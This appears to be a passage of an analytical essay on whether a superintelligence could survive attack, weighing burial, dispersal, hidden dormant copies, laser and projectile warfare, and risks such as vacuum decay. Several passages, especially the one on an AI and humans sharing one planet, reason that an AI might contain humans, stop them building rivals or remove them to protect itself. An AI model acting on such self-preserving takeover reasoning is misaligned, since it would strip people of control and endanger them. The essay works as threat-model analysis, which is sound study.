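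In June 2025 the United States bombed another Iranian plant, Fordow, which lay under 80 to 90 metres of rock. In an opinion piece, *Last year's Bunker-Buster success may not be repeatable at Pickaxe Mountain*, Lerner (2026) relays an American general's account that the bombs went in through the ventilation shafts instead of through the rock. Lerner warns that Iran could lay out the shafts differently at a new site.

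Attackers without nuclear weapons have found it hard to reach deeply buried targets. In 2008 the head of the American agency responsible for such weapons told senators that "the defense is prevailing", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. But the Pentagon has been testing munitions that may go deeper than the bombs used in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026).

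Burial also hides the result of an attack. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, points out that American estimates of the delay caused by the 2025 strikes ranged from a few months to years. This uncertainty could deter an attacker that needed to be sure of success, but one with the means to keep bombing would do so.

A few kilometres of rock would probably protect a superintelligence from most of what humans could do today, as long as it also guarded the openings. It would offer little protection from a rival with the energy of a star.

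### Distance, movement and interception

Beams spread as they travel, so distance weakens them. An infrared laser with a mirror one kilometre wide could focus on a spot less than 400 metres across at the Earth's distance from the Sun. At one light year the spot would be about 23,000 kilometres across and four billion times fainter. The attacker could compensate with a larger mirror. Projectiles lose almost no energy over the same distance, but they have to survive the journey. Hoang (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculates that dust could wear half a millimetre off a spacecraft travelling at a fifth of light speed.

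Distance also gives the defender time, but not much against a fast projectile. A projectile launched at 0.9 of light speed from as far away as the Sun is from the Earth would arrive only 55 seconds after the light from its launch. A computer that began to accelerate at a hundredth of Earth's gravity when it detected the launch would move about 150 metres, roughly half the sphere's 306-metre radius.

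Constant random movement works better. The attacker sees where the target was 500 seconds ago, and the projectile needs another 550 seconds to get there. By then the same acceleration could have moved the target by up to 55 kilometres in any direction. The attacker would need more than 30,000 unguided projectiles to cover every place the target might be. Lasers have the same aiming problem, and over interstellar distances the delay grows to years.

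This would take an enormous amount of fuel, because a year of such movement adds up to a speed change of 3,100 km/s, more than 100 times the Earth's speed around the Sun. Small spacecraft could make gentler movements, but these would help less against a projectile that could steer.

Interception takes little material, since a few milligrams in the right place can destroy a one-kilogram projectile. The difficulty is getting it there in time, which requires a defender to see the projectile coming and already have something near its path. Interception can't stop a laser, because no warning can travel faster than the beam. A defender may also miss a small, slow object that gives off almost no heat.

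### Dispersal and copies

The agent could spread itself out instead of defending one place. Turyshev calculates that a gigawatt of computing would need 10,000 spacecraft of 100 kilowatts each, so losing one would remove 0.01% of the total. If they were 1,000 kilometres apart, a one-megaton bomb that destroyed one would expose each of its nearest neighbours to only as much energy as a quarter of a second of sunlight. Much of this energy would be X-rays, so the electronics would need shielding. In a design from *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), a few centimetres of cooling water and aluminium around each two-kilowatt unit provide shielding and carry away heat.

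Dispersal slows communication. A cube of 10,000 spacecraft at that spacing would be about 21,000 kilometres wide, and a signal would take 0.07 seconds to cross it, while chips operate in billionths of a second. Lloyd explains that large computers suit work that can be split into parallel parts. A superintelligence might need to do some of its thinking in one place.

Complete copies avoid this delay and protect better than a wall of the same mass. A diamond wall one metre thick around the 306-metre sphere would weigh about four million tonnes. Turyshev estimates that a computing spacecraft needs 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt, so the same mass could build 70 to 120 complete gigawatt computers.

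A projectile weighing a few kilograms could also wreck a copy weighing tens of thousands of tonnes, but the copies still help because the attacker has to find them all. The attacker can detect running copies by their heat, but a dormant copy can be small, cold and buried in any of a vast number of asteroids until something wakes it after an attack.

Copies do not protect against a flaw they all share or against vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

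### The physical assumptions

A superintelligence might survive as a scattered, partly hidden population of copies even if an attacker could destroy any one of them. This claim depends on five assumptions about the physical world.

| Assumption | Defences that need it most | How well known physics supports it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack travels faster than light | Distance, movement, interception, dispersal | Very well: relativity has passed every test so far | An attack can arrive before any sign of it, and distance buys no time |
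| No unknown force can serve as a weapon | All of them | Fairly well at everyday energies, but physics is incomplete | A weapon might pass through rock or reach every copy at once |
| The attacker's energy has a limit | Burial, thick walls, copies | Well for humans today; for a rival, the limit is whatever it controls | No wall is thick enough, and the attacker can strike every possible hiding place |
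| The defender can detect an approach | Interception, last-minute movement | Partly: engines give off heat, but cold objects are hard to see and beams give no warning | Only defences that work without warning remain |
| The agent has room to disperse | Dispersal, copies | Well for an agent in space; poorly for one that still depends on a few data centres | A single attack can destroy everything |

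## Scenario studies of war between galaxies

Distance and room to disperse protect an agent best when its enemy is in another galaxy. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) imagines Andromeda attacking the Milky Way from 2.5 million light years away. In each galaxy, AIs run a Kardashev III civilisation, one that uses the energy output of a whole galaxy. Both civilisations are technologically mature, and their resources are within a factor of ten of each other. Millidge assumes that nothing travels faster than light, and he leaves out diplomacy, allies, espionage and hacking. He warns that he isn't a physicist.

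Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would need far less energy than its attacker. The war might last millions or even billions of years and would probably use up more than the conquered galaxy was worth. But an unprepared defender could lose most of what it had in the first strike. Some of Millidge's figures are badly wrong, but correcting them changes these conclusions surprisingly little.

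### Lasers

Millidge's attacker surrounds its stars with Dyson spheres and uses them to power phased arrays, which are large groups of lasers synchronised to act as one. The attacker aims 10³⁵ watts, about 1% of its galaxy's light, at a region a few hundred kilometres in radius. Intergalactic space is so empty that almost no light is lost on the way. The defender has no warning, as with any laser attack. It can't treat the arrays as a sign of hostility either, since a peaceful civilisation might use them to transmit power.

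According to Millidge, this beam would vaporise the Earth in 10 microseconds. Breaking the Earth apart takes about 2.2 × 10³² joules, so the time is actually

2.2 × 10³² / 10³⁵ = 2.2 × 10⁻³ seconds,

or about two milliseconds. This mistake makes no practical difference, but Millidge also makes the laser far too small. Light from a circular array of diameter *D* spreads out by diffraction. At wavelength λ and distance *L*, it covers a spot with a radius of about

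*r* = 1.22 λ*L*/*D*.

With a wavelength of one micrometre, a spot 200 kilometres in radius requires an array of

*D* = 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.4 × 10²² / (2 × 10⁵) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres.

This is about one astronomical unit (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun, whereas Millidge proposes arrays thousands of kilometres wide. The same limit applies to telescopes, and he is roughly right that a telescope would have to be about 100 AU wide to make out something one kilometre across in Andromeda.

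A civilisation that builds Dyson spheres could probably build a large enough laser array, since a sphere the size of the Earth's orbit is two AU across, but it would have to keep the whole array aligned to within a fraction of a micrometre. A smaller array, 5,000 kilometres wide, would also destroy a planet. Its beam would spread to a radius of nearly six million kilometres. The Earth would catch only about a millionth of the beam's 10³⁵ watts, but that would still pull the planet apart in about half an hour.

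*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), a technical article by the blogger sgeos, concludes that lasers are ineffective between galaxies. It calculates that the beam from an array one kilometre wide would spread to a spot about three light years across. Even with the greatest steady power that the Milky Way's central black hole could supply, the beam would then be only 67 times as intense as sunlight at the Earth.

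The largest array in the article is 10,000 kilometres wide. The article lists the width of its spot as 20 AU, but the calculation gives 0.02 AU. With the correct figure and the same power source, this array would pull the Earth apart in about a second, so diffraction rules out only small lasers.

### Targeting delay

Astronomers in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam they fire takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. To hit a target, they have to predict where it will be five million years after the light they see left it. This delay is the defender's main protection against lasers.

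Suppose a habitat changes its velocity by 30 metres per second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, in a direction the attacker can't predict. Five million years later it could be anywhere within about half a light year of its expected position. An attacker firing a beam 200 kilometres in radius a thousand times a second would need around 18 billion years to search that area.

The attacker could widen the beam to cover the whole area at once, but a 10³⁵-watt beam would then be no more intense than sunlight at the Earth. Changing speed by only one metre per second would not protect the habitat, because the attacker could then cover every possible position with a beam 900 times as intense, which would heat an unprotected habitat to well over 1,000°C.

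Millidge advises defenders to take their stars apart and share the hydrogen among billions of randomly moving habitats, which would use it as fusion fuel. He also advises them to make sure that anything they can't move is expendable. Shielding a fixed site against a long laser attack might take several stars' worth of material.

Stars and planets are much easier targets than moving habitats, but hitting one with a narrow beam would require an extremely accurate forecast of its position. If the attacker's estimate of the Earth's velocity were wrong by 40 nanometres per second, the beam would be off by the Earth's radius after five million years. A beam one AU in radius would allow for errors of up to a millimetre per second. It could still pull the Earth apart in about two weeks, and would kill everything on the surface much sooner.

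Millidge also suggests hiding important equipment behind a large black hole, which would absorb the beam. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned review, correctly objects that black holes focus light behind them. An attacker who knew where the equipment was could aim slightly to one side of the black hole, and its gravity would bend the beam onto the equipment. The review also identifies the mistake about the laser's size, but its own figure is hundreds to thousands of times too large.

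### Relativistic kill vehicles

A relativistic kill vehicle can correct its aim in flight. In Millidge's scenario, the attacker launches the vehicles towards a broad region of the Milky Way. Over the last ten thousand to a hundred thousand years of the flight, the vehicles survey the defender's habitats, choose targets and steer towards them. Each vehicle could also split into many smaller projectiles near the end.

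Since projectiles travel more slowly than light, the defender may see them coming. If it detects a projectile of speed *v* at a distance *L*, the warning time is

*W* = *L*/*v* − *L*/*c*.

| Projectile speed | Energy per kilogram | Warning if the launch is seen | Warning if first seen 1,000 light years away | Warning if first seen 100 AU away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9*c* | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ J | 278,000 years | 111 years | 1.5 hours |
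| 0.99*c* | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 25,000 years | 10 years | 8 minutes |
| 0.999*c* | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ J | 2,500 years | 1 year | 50 seconds |
| 0.999999*c* | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ J | 2.5 years | 9 hours | 0.05 seconds |

Anders Sandberg, who studied the long-term future at Oxford, had already argued in a 2023 interview, *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, that distance favours the defender. He said that somebody on Mars, for example, would have months to move out of the way of a missile. A reader objected that future weapons would travel at or close to the speed of light, so nobody would see them until they hit.

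The table shows that this is a serious problem if the defender detects projectiles late. By the time the target sees a projectile 100 AU away moving at 0.9 of light speed, the projectile is only 10 AU away. However, the target can dodge a laser without any warning by constantly moving at random. A steerable projectile is more dangerous to a moving target than a laser is, but it can't reach the speed of light.

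Flying very close to light speed also has disadvantages for the attacker. A projectile needs more than 500 times as much energy to reach 0.999999 of light speed as to reach 0.9. A sideways push of a given strength changes its course about 300 times less, so the defender would find it harder to deflect, but it would also be less able to follow a moving target. Gas in the target galaxy would deliver about 22 gigawatts to each square metre of the projectile's front, compared with 120 kilowatts at the lower speed, making the projectile more likely to break up or to glow brightly enough for the defender to notice.

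Once the defender has found a projectile, it only has to push the projectile off course. Lasers could blind the projectile's sensors and push it sideways by boiling away part of its surface. The pressure of the laser light alone would also be enough. Changing the sideways speed of a one-kilogram projectile by 25 metres per second, at 0.9 of light speed, takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ joules of light, or about one part in seven million of the energy the attacker gave it. That change in speed would carry the projectile 100 kilometres off course in a little over an hour.

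Millidge's claim that deflecting a projectile takes less energy than launching it holds up well. The projectile could use its thrusters to correct its course, and most of the defender's light might miss, but even if only a millionth of the light hit, the defender would use a seventh as much energy as the attacker.

The defender does not necessarily win, because neither side is short of energy. The attacker's 10³⁵ watts could supply enough energy in just over a second to launch a quintillion (10¹⁸) one-kilogram projectiles at 0.9 of light speed. If the defender failed to find one in a billion, a billion would still get through.

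Millidge expects the defender to detect projectiles using sensors spread hundreds of thousands of light years into space and clouds of dust that would damage the projectiles and light them up. The attacker would make its projectiles cold and dark, and send their heat away from the defender in a narrow beam. He thinks the defender has the advantage in detection, but admits that this "is not guaranteed".

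### Invasion ships and self-replicating probes

An invasion ship has to slow down when it arrives. If its exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship braking from 0.9 of light speed has to start braking with about 2.5 million kilograms for every kilogram it lands. The exhaust points towards the defender, so braking reveals the ship's position, possibly for thousands of years. The ship could slow down without fuel by dragging a magnetic sail through thin gas, but Millidge says this would give off radiation in all directions.

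Any surviving invaders would face a civilisation with all its industry close at hand, while their own supplies were millions of light years away. Millidge expects invaders to succeed only after long bombardment has damaged the defences. These invaders would probably be small probes that could settle among the ruins, copy themselves and eventually build their own lasers. From inside the galaxy, they would see their targets with a delay of only hundreds or thousands of years.

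*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* treats such probes as the most dangerous weapon, because they use the target galaxy's own matter and energy. They could travel at a tenth of light speed and arrive in 25 million years. At that speed, the ship described above would need only 2.7 kilograms for each kilogram it landed. If each probe made ten copies every 5,000 years, a million probes would become 10¹⁷ in about 55,000 years.

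The article argues that a single missed probe would defeat the defence. If the defender had a 99.9999% chance of stopping each of a million independent probes, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got through. To keep that chance below one in a billion, the level Christiano suggested for serious trouble from humans, the defender would have to miss fewer than one probe in 10¹⁵.

This is too pessimistic about a galaxy that somebody already occupies. A probe that landed there would need material that nobody else was using or watching, and its factories would give off heat as they grew. The defender would have thousands of years to notice before the probe had made ten copies. The article itself suggests placing defences at every star instead of relying on a perimeter. But if a probe did stay hidden for long enough, distance would no longer put the attacker at a disadvantage, so Millidge's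 defender has to watch its own galaxy as carefully as the space around it.

The probes might also break down on the way. The article estimates that radiation would change every bit in an unprotected probe's memory several times during a 25-million-year journey. Error correction could deal with this, but nobody has tested a machine for anywhere near that long.

### The price of being hard to hit

With the corrected figures, a prepared defender would still be very hard to destroy, but the defences Millidge recommends would take a lot of energy. Lifting all the Sun's gas out of its gravity would take roughly 6 × 10⁴¹ joules, around one part in 2,000 of the about 1.2 × 10⁴⁵ joules that fusing all its hydrogen could release. That fraction is hundreds of millions of times larger than the trillionth that Christiano thought would be enough to secure a civilisation against humans.

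The comparison is slightly unfair, because Christiano's attackers were human and Millidge's control a galaxy. A civilisation might also dismantle its stars anyway to stop them wasting fuel, in which case the defence would require little more. But Millidge says a dispersed civilisation also gives up some speed and depth of thought for safety, since the fastest large minds need to be compact.

Rob Wiblin presented Millidge's argument to a wider audience in a 2026 episode for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that produces a podcast. He repeats the mistake about time, saying that the laser would destroy the Earth in "a few microseconds", although the energy and power he gives imply a millisecond. He agrees with Millidge that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Even an AI that only wanted to make paper clips would make more by converting its own galaxy than by attacking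 its neighbours.

This argument concerns attacks for profit. Millidge acknowledges that a civilisation that hated another might keep attacking at a loss. Wiblin replies that an attacker with a specific complaint might get what it wanted with less effort by negotiating. Neither examines fear of a future rival in much detail, but Millidge concludes that a mature civilisation is almost impossible to remove and a young one is easy to destroy. If so, an established civilisation that expects a newcomer to become dangerous should attack early. A superintelligence might have the same reason to attack humans if they were about to build a rival.

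Wiblin describes present-day humanity as "maximally vulnerable", since everyone lives on one planet with a predictable orbit. He exaggerates when he says the orbit is predictable billions of years ahead. The solar system is chaotic, so astronomers can't predict where the Earth will be along its orbit much more than 100 million years from now. But an attacker in Andromeda would need to predict the Earth's position only five million years ahead.

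He isn't very worried about aliens, because none has destroyed the Earth in the past billion years. He thinks people could have backup settlements in random orbits around the Sun within the next thousand years.

### Shorter distances

The defender's advantage depends heavily on distance. Wiblin says attacking would be futile between galaxies tens or hundreds of millions of light years apart. At the largest scales, Sandberg expects peace because the expansion of space will carry civilisations out of each other's reach.

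Millidge thinks a war between neighbouring solar systems, or between two sides in the same galaxy, would be much more evenly balanced than one between galaxies, though the defender would still have a small advantage. *Colder Wars* describes interstellar wars that are worse for defenders, in which solar systems don't see fast ships coming until it is too late. Sandberg thinks the advantage may change more than once as distances grow. Space travel might first make fighting harder, then easier once civilisations learned to move well between stars, and then harder again across a galaxy.

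The next table shows how far a target would be from its predicted position if it changed its speed by 30 metres per second as soon as the light that gives the attacker its latest view had left the target.

| Distance between attacker and target | Total delay for a laser | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 4 metres |
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 77 metres |
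| Earth to Mars, at a typical distance | 25 minutes | 45 kilometres |
| Earth to Neptune | 8 hours | 900 kilometres |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 8.5 years | 8 million kilometres |
| The Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years | half a light year |

The first row favours the attacker because it ignores the difficulty of sending a laser beam round the planet. Near the Earth, a manoeuvre that would defeat a galaxy's lasers wouldn't move a large spacecraft by its own length. Sandberg considers Earth orbit especially dangerous because everything there is close together and moving fast.

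The political scientist Daniel Deudney, discussed in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, warns that giant lasers could do damage across the inner solar system as quickly as ballistic missiles can across the Earth. In the outer solar system, an attack would take too long to count as instantaneous.

Distance may also remove reasons to fight. *Space settlement and the time of perils* observes that Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war, presumably because they have so little to do with each other. Two galaxies would compete for almost nothing until one attacked. But an AI and humans on the same planet would use the same land, sunlight and electricity, and either could upset the other just by expanding.

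### An AI and humans on one planet

Very little of Millidge's argument about distance applies on Earth. A radio signal can reach the far side of the planet in under a tenth of a second, and an intercontinental missile, which a data centre can't dodge, gets there in about half an hour. The AI might be able to send its software elsewhere in time, since a ten-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 100 gigabits per second. But it would need suitable computers at the other end, and people might be able to attack those too.

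Backup copies would help the AI, as they help Millidge's galaxy, but the same enemy could reach all of them. Humans also wouldn't have to make a long journey, as an attacking galaxy would, because they already live near the AI's power stations and factories.

Millidge's civilisations are also evenly matched, whereas a superintelligence and unaided humans are not. An AI that controlled all the Sun's power would have about twenty trillion times as much as humanity uses now. It could rebuild whatever people destroyed and make its defences far larger than any weapon they could build. An AI in a few data centres has no such advantage, even if it thinks much better than its owners.

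Superior resources would protect a mature AI from ordinary human weapons, but it would still have to discover any secret rival project early. Distances on Earth are short enough that the AI could detect a suspicious factory and respond almost at once. Someone guarding a whole galaxy might not learn of a hidden factory for tens of thousands of years.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers placing a superintelligent guard aboard every spacecraft sent to colonise another star, to stop the colonists from launching probes to seize other people's resources. The proposal relies on surveillance because a distant authority would learn of a violation years too late. A superintelligence on Earth could use such guards to contain humans, and would learn of violations much sooner.

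Humans are in some ways more like the probes that have already landed in Millidge's galaxy than the attackers in Andromeda, because they are inside the area the AI wants to protect, can gather resources there, and might build something dangerous. Millidge's defender watches for any such probe and destroys it at once. An AI with the same policy might remove humans as soon as it could, or at least stop them from building advanced technology.

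## Arguments that attack will beat defence for distant descendants

The shield reply works only if the shield keeps holding as human technology improves. Two writers on the far future give reasons to doubt that any defence can do this. The economist Robin Hanson worries that raiders will one day be able to find everything worth taking. Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, worries that somebody will build a weapon that no defence can stop. Both were writing mainly about humanity's descendants, not about an AI guarding itself against people.

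### Raiders who can find everything

In *Beware General Visible Prey* (2015), reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson imagines descendants who have spread through the solar system but can't yet reach other stars. They have used up most of nature and all depend on much the same resources, so almost anything one group owns is useful to another. Better sensors and spacecraft let them see and reach nearly everything of value. If enough of them started raiding each other with no thought for the future, they might take everything and end civilisation.

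Nature rarely works like this, and ecologists' equations for predators and prey show why. If there are *N* prey and *P* predators, their numbers change at the rates

d*N*/d*t* = *gN* − *aNP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baNP* − *mP*.

Here *g* is the growth rate of the prey, *a* is the share of the prey that each predator catches in a given time, *b* is the number of new predators that each catch supports, and *m* is the predators' death rate. Predators catch prey at the rate *aNP*, so each predator catches fewer as prey become scarce, and most predators starve before they find the last prey.

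This protection disappears if predators can catch the last prey as easily as the first. Suppose ten raiders live off 100 stores and nobody builds new ones. If each raider takes one store a year, none remain after ten years. If each raider instead finds 1% of the remaining stores a year, about 37 remain after ten years, because the number left after *t* years is 100e^(−0.1*t*).

Scarcity alone only slows the raiders down, since the same formula leaves less than one store after 47 years. The last stores survive only if the raiders starve or give up. If a raider needs one store every five years to live, raiding stops being worthwhile when fewer than 20 stores remain, which happens after about 16 years. Better surveillance lowers that threshold. If each raider could find 5% of the stores a year, raiding would stay worthwhile until only four were left, which would take less than seven years.

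Hanson's real-life example is a granary in a famine. Starving people who can get into one don't stop when it runs low, so granaries in famines are usually either well guarded or empty. He thinks that distance used to protect foragers from each other, and that farmers could often escape to mountains, jungle or the sea. A reader objected that foragers in richer country fought a lot. Moving into the solar system would increase distances once, but Hanson expects travel and surveillance to keep improving until they cancel the benefit.

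Hanson thinks even the roughly 100 billion comets around the Sun are few enough for raiders to map and track. Whether raiders could do this depends on how many probes they have. If each probe inspected one comet a month and travel took no time, a million probes would need more than 8,000 years to check them all, while a billion would need about eight. Hanson gives no such figures, and he admits that the outcome depends on how small a group could restart civilisation and how many groups hide. He notes that raiders get less from a hostile takeover if their victims store value in many different ways.

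One of a superintelligence's better defences would be to hide dormant copies of itself in asteroids. Easy surveillance would weaken this defence, because a rival with a billion probes could search for the copies. But unaided humans would have far fewer sensors and spacecraft than the superintelligence, so better surveillance would mostly help it watch them. Hanson's scenario also needs many competing groups with nobody able to stop the raiding, whereas a superintelligence that kept humans contained would be stopping it.

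### War between expanding civilisations

Hanson wrote about war again in *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), also in *Our Future*. He imagines civilisations that spread at about half the speed of light, visibly changing everything they reach, until they meet each other. He estimates that about one arises per million galaxies and that, if humans became such a civilisation, they would meet the others in about a billion years. Each would have reached nearly the best possible technology long before then.

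He agrees with Millidge that unpredictable movement defeats long-range beams, and adds that civilisations would stay away from stars an enemy could make explode. Whoever had more military resources close to a battle would tend to win it.

The danger is that one side might spend millions of years moving much of its interior's resources to the border. If the defender's advantage were small enough, the side with the larger stockpile could conquer the other, perhaps without much fighting. For example, if an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, a side with four times the defender's forces can advance. Hanson suggests it might advance at 2% of the speed of light. Over the roughly 100 billion years before the expansion of space cuts galaxy clusters off from each other, it would travel about two billion light years.

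Each civilisation would have to decide how much to devote to its border before it knew anything about its neighbours, so fear alone might lead them all to waste most of what they had. Hanson says this requires civilisations that plan for the very long term, can move military resources quickly and efficiently, and have governments strong enough to collect the taxes but too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering. He claims only that a modest advantage for defenders might not be enough, not that attack beats defence.

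Humans on Earth could not stockpile more than a superintelligence that controlled the rest of the solar system. If local resources decide battles, the superintelligence would have an overwhelming advantage. Fear of distant civilisations might also make it easier for the superintelligence to tolerate humans, because it would be building most of its defences anyway.

### Why more settlements can mean more danger

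In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) looks for disasters that could destroy a civilisation of any size, whether or not anyone wins a war. Spreading to other planets protects people from asteroids and nuclear war, and spreading to other stars protects them from an exploding sun. Neither protects them from a disaster that starts in one place and spreads everywhere, and every new settlement is another place where such a disaster could start.

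Even a tiny risk adds up when enough independent actors run it for long enough. Suppose 100,000 star systems each have a 10⁻⁷ chance per century of starting a disaster that destroys all of them. Over 10,000 years, or 100 centuries, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^(100,000 × 100) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%.

The chance of disaster is about 10% over 1,000 years and about 99.995% over 100,000 years. A single star system with the same yearly risk would have only a 0.001% chance of disaster over 10,000 years. A yearly risk compounds over time for one agent too, but here it also grows with the number of actors.

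Replying to Stone, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a simple model in which settling more planets first helps and then hurts. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle a dead planet, so civilisation ends only if all the planets die in the same century. With *n* planets, the chance of this is roughly

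0.1ⁿ + *n* × 10⁻⁶.

The risk of losing everything in a given century is 10% with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest with six, at about seven in a million. After that, each extra planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is 63% (using the exact formula, since the approximation fails there). Ord chose the numbers only to illustrate the pattern.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that such a disaster is possible, that nobody can stop it once it starts, and that the risk from each actor never falls. Stone tries to support the first two assumptions with a list of ten possible dangers, from time travel to collisions with other universes. Most are too speculative to say much about. He accepts that people could dismiss each one, but finds it hard to believe that all ten are impossible.

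He also thinks he has probably listed fewer than half of the dangers that exist. To see how quickly people discover new ones, he grouped 100 threats to Earth from space by the decade in which somebody first described them. The rate of discovery seemed to have peaked, which is mildly reassuring, but he warns that a superintelligence might discover many more.

### Self-replicating weapons and strange matter

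The science fiction writer Charlie Stross, whom both Hanson and Stone quote, proposed that a single malicious civilisation could sterilise a galaxy. It would send out one machine that copies itself, builds giant lasers and fires on any planet with signs of technology. Stone is certain that self-replicating machines are possible and puts the chance that they could end a galactic civilisation at 75%. He imagines a machine that studies each defence and redesigns itself to get past it.

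Any defender could redesign its defences too, so this doesn't show that the attacker would win. The machine's factories could also reveal it by their heat, as with the invading probes discussed earlier. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who replied to Stone, pointed out that Stross's machines kill civilisations before those civilisations develop advanced technology. He thought an advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy the machines before they became dangerous. Hanson doubts that such killers would last, because some of them would probably switch to rapid growth when they seemed to control a large enough region. If they succeeded, the others would have little chance of stopping them.

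A young superintelligence is more vulnerable to these machines than an established one. If humans released them while most of the solar system was still empty, the machines could grow as fast as the superintelligence did.

Strange matter is a hypothetical kind of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two types found in ordinary protons and neutrons. If it is more stable than ordinary matter, a droplet of it might convert whatever it touches into strange matter and throw off more droplets. Colliding neutron stars might make strange matter, because they compress matter enough to break up its protons and neutrons.

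Stone puts the chance that strange matter is a real danger at 20%, and the chance that, if so, it could end a galactic civilisation at 80%. The second figure looks too high. Most models predict that droplets of strange matter would be positively charged, so they would repel atomic nuclei, which are also positive. The droplets would also have to cross the gaps between stars and hit something. Stone himself calls the danger "probably solvable" for a very advanced civilisation, which he thinks might drive the droplets away with gravitational waves.

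### How vacuum decay would spread

Vacuum decay is the strongest item on the list, because nobody has suggested a way to stop it once it starts. Empty space contains fields, including the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. These fields may be in a metastable state, meaning one that is stable against small disturbances but is not the lowest-energy state available. A large enough disturbance could push a small region into a lower-energy state, and that region might then grow.

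*Destroying the universe*, an online essay that asks how hard it would be to trigger this, compares the region to a bubble in a fizzy drink. Making the bubble's surface takes energy, while converting its inside releases energy. For a bubble of radius *R*, the total is

*E* = 4π*R*²σ − (4/3)π*R*³ε,

where σ is the energy needed for each unit of surface and ε is the energy released by each unit of volume. Surface grows with the square of the radius and volume with its cube, so small bubbles shrink and large ones grow. The turning point is *R* = 2σ/ε. Above this size, the bubble expands at nearly the speed of light, and no warning could arrive much before its wall.

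Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* contrasts vacuum decay with disasters such as asteroid strikes and exploding stars, which leave behind rock and gas that could form new planets. Matter as we know it could not exist inside the bubble. The article also reports that, on physicists' best estimates, decay by pure chance is extremely unlikely. The possibility of chance decay gives a superintelligence little reason to fear humans, because killing them would not make it any rarer. A superintelligence would care only about whether humans could cause decay.

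### What physicists think about triggering it

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked physicists about each of these possibilities separately. They identified 105 researchers with enough expertise and received 20 replies, 17 of them from researchers who had published on vacuum decay.

The first question was how likely the apparent vacuum is to be "in fact only metastable, so that vacuum decay is physically possible". The average answer was 45.6%, but the answers varied widely. Seven people chose between 70% and 95%, mostly because the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, predicts a metastable vacuum. Another seven chose 10% or less, and many of them suspected that the theory fails at the extremely high energies that matter here. The remaining six answered 50%, often to mean that nobody can know.

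The second question was how likely it is, assuming a metastable vacuum, that decay "could reliably be induced (purposefully or accidentally) with arbitrarily advanced technology". Eleven of the 20 answered 0%. Four of them reasoned that if anything could trigger decay, some natural event would already have done so. Five answered between 90% and 100%, because they thought sufficiently advanced technology can do anything physics permits. They suggested triggering decay with artificial black holes or particle accelerators as large as the Sun.

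Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8% for this question, which can't be right. They describe five answers of at least 90%, one of 50% and one of 10%. These add up to at least 510 percentage points, so the average across 20 people must be at least 25.5%. Multiplying 25.5% by the 45.6% gives a chance of about 12% that somebody could trigger decay, while the published average gives about 9%. Neither product is very meaningful, because hardly anybody gave a middling answer to the second question.

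The sample is small, and the people who replied may not be typical. Some physicists refused to take part because they feared the press would use the results to attack existing colliders. The researchers suspect that the same fear led some respondents to give lower answers, perhaps without realising it.

In his essay, Stone put the chance that vacuum decay is a real danger at 50%. Finnveden objected that this matched the survey's estimate of whether decay is possible, and that the estimate of whether anyone could cause it was much lower. Stone replied that one respondent had persuaded him that anything physics allows is achievable with arbitrarily advanced technology. As a counter-example, Finnveden gave a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, which physics can describe but nobody could build, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

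### The obstacle is precision, not energy

*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that the vacuum is metastable at about 90%, higher than the physicists do, and the chance that a galactic civilisation could trigger its decay at 25%. About 10% comes from the Higgs field and 16% from whatever theory combines gravity with quantum mechanics. The essay says the 16% is a guess. It considers triggering decay very unlikely with only the solar system's resources.

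The smallest Higgs bubble that would grow contains less than a kilojoule of energy, roughly enough to warm a cup of tea by one degree. But that energy has to converge on a tiny region as a precisely coordinated wave of Higgs particles, and smashing ordinary particles together produces heat and debris instead. An accelerator powerful enough to make even one suitable Higgs particle might be about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon, and the bubble needs many such particles at once.

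Some physicists think microscopic black holes could trigger decay more easily, though the essay gives this only a 20% chance. Making one would probably require even more extreme collisions. With existing methods, an accelerator able to reach the necessary energy would be nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Stronger electric fields could make it much shorter, but nobody knows how to produce them.

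The absence of naturally triggered vacuum decay doesn't show that an engineer couldn't trigger it. Particles from space hit the atmosphere with as much as 50 times the collision energy of the largest collider on Earth without triggering it, so present colliders are safe. But those collisions involve only two particles at a time, and nature has probably never produced a carefully timed collision of a huge number of particles.

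### Defence, monitors and governments

Finnveden thought attack was less than 50% likely to have the advantage in mature technology. He relied on a single argument, Millidge's point about unpredictable movement, and said he wasn't very confident. The argument doesn't apply to a weapon that destroys everything in its path. Finnveden remained especially concerned about vacuum decay.

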